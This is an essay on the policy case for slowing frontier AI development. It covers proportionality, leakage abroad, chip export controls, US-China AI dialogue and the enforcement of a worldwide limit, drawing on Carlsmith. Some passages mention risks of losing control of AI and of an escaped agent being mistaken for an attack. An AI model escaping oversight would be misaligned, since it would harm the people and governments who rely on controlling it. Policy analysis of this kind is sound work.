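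European law requires a burden to be suited to its aim. A two-year national slowdown would fail that test if its only aim was to postpone something that foreign developers would do within months, but a shorter one could pass. Congress could also make a slowdown lapse when independent evaluators find that a foreign rival has caught up, although a single careless rival that caught up would then release every developer from it.

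A legislature might instead compel a slowdown to convince another government that it is serious about an agreement. Carlsmith thinks credible signals of this kind make cooperation more likely. This aim seems legitimate, but developers would then be contributing to the country's diplomacy as well as taking precautions with their own models, so they would have a better claim to compensation than a developer that has to secure its weights.

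### Leakage and the tax that capital can escape

A national safety law may also cause leakage, the shift of a regulated activity to places or firms the law does not reach. Suppose a law prevents ten dangerous training runs a year at home, but investors and engineers who move abroad start three more there. Leakage is then 30 per cent, and there are seven fewer runs worldwide. The law increases the total risk only if each run abroad is more than about 3.3 times as risky as each run it prevented. A model that a Chinese company would have trained anyway isn't leakage, though opponents of regulation often treat it as such.

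Governments have the same trouble with taxes. A country that raises its tax on profits may lose companies to a neighbour with a lower rate, but land can't be moved to avoid a tax. Frontier development falls between the two. A data centre is almost as hard to move as land, but engineers can emigrate and anyone with access to the weights can copy them abroad. A factory that moves abroad reduces tax revenue but probably hurts nobody, whereas a dangerous model trained abroad can still harm the country its developer left.

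G. A. Cohen compared rich people who warn that high taxes would make them work less to a kidnapper demanding ransom. The kidnapper can truthfully tell a parent that children should be with their parents and that the child will come home only if the parent pays, and conclude that the parent should pay. The parent may have to accept this argument, but the kidnapper can't decently make it, because he is the reason the child won't come home without payment. Congress may likewise have to allow for a developer's threat to move abroad if a safety law passes, but the threat doesn't give the developer a moral excuse. This criticism doesn't apply to a developer that would stay and only predicts that its customers will switch to a Chinese model.

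### Reaching foreign developers

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinational companies. If a subsidiary pays only 5 per cent in one country, the parent company's government can collect the other 10, so moving profits saves much less. A state can do something similar with safety by setting conditions for selling in its market. The European AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer that moves out of Europe to escape the Act must also give up its European customers.

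Making market access conditional on safety rules is fair because the rules apply equally to foreign and domestic companies. This approach works best when the market is large and the danger comes from using the product there. It does little to restrain a criminal who downloads a free model or a foreign developer that sells only in its own country.

Export controls are meant to slow foreign developers directly by denying them advanced chips. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. But Chinese companies could rent better chips in other countries' data centres, which is a case of leakage. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at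 APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

The controls delay competitors, but not indefinitely. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power required for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a real pause, although AI that does research could speed up their improvement again.

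Chip controls also don't give China any assurance. If American developers race ahead while their government holds Chinese developers back, China has no reason to see the controls as part of a shared effort. The controls could support an agreement if Washington also slowed American developers and offered to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint that it could verify.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

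China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments promised another exchange in November. Before that month's summit, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

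After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. The agreement didn't appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

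An incident channel is well worth having because it could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But none of these agreements limits what a developer may train, so none gives either government a reason to expect restraint from the other. Xi sounds keener on cooperation than Trump does. In July Xi said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", but he was urging countries to use open-source AI. That may be good for poorer countries, but it would make leakage harder to control.

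The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December. If they wanted to discuss limits, sharing testing methods would be a sensible first step, because neither could verify the other's compliance with a safety standard that they measured differently.

### Who would enforce a worldwide limit?

Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile if it bound everyone. Like Bostrom, he counts the deaths that safe superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime, but he also counts other disasters. By his figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He wants governments to act now to build the means of slowing down, in case the evidence gets worse.

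He worries most about the power this would require. At home, a regulator can approve models without building any, as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Rival companies can show it their secrets because it doesn't compete with them. Hostile countries have no such neutral body. If an American developer had to explain to international inspectors why its next model was safe, the US government would assume that the developer's methods would soon reach the Chinese government. The countries could avoid this problem by merging their work into a single project, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. Either solution would give a very small group enormous power.

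Verification raises a similar problem. Inspectors can look for large data centres, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A small team improving algorithms in secret is much harder to find. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule this out would be frightening in itself, even if AI helped to protect people's privacy.

A country that could enforce limits on everyone else might also provoke the war it hoped to avoid. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The United States could stake its reputation on a public promise, but a country with overwhelming power might not care much about its reputation. Its rivals would also have to trust every later president. Patell and Guest think reassurance would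 be easier if the rivals weren't sure such a lead was possible, since even a modest gain in trust might then keep the peace.

Carlsmith suggests reducing these dangers by dividing oversight among independent bodies, limiting how long their powers last and requiring them to work openly. He also mentions that countries could build their approved data centres where the others could destroy them if the agreement broke down. This would give each side some assurance without a single dominant enforcer, although a false alarm might start a war.

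Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition monitoring computing power could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. Staying that confident for decades would probably require the kind of surveillance he fears. A legislature that makes its developers slow down in the hope of a worldwide agreement should therefore make sure that they and its own researchers spend the first few years on safety work, because it may not get many more.
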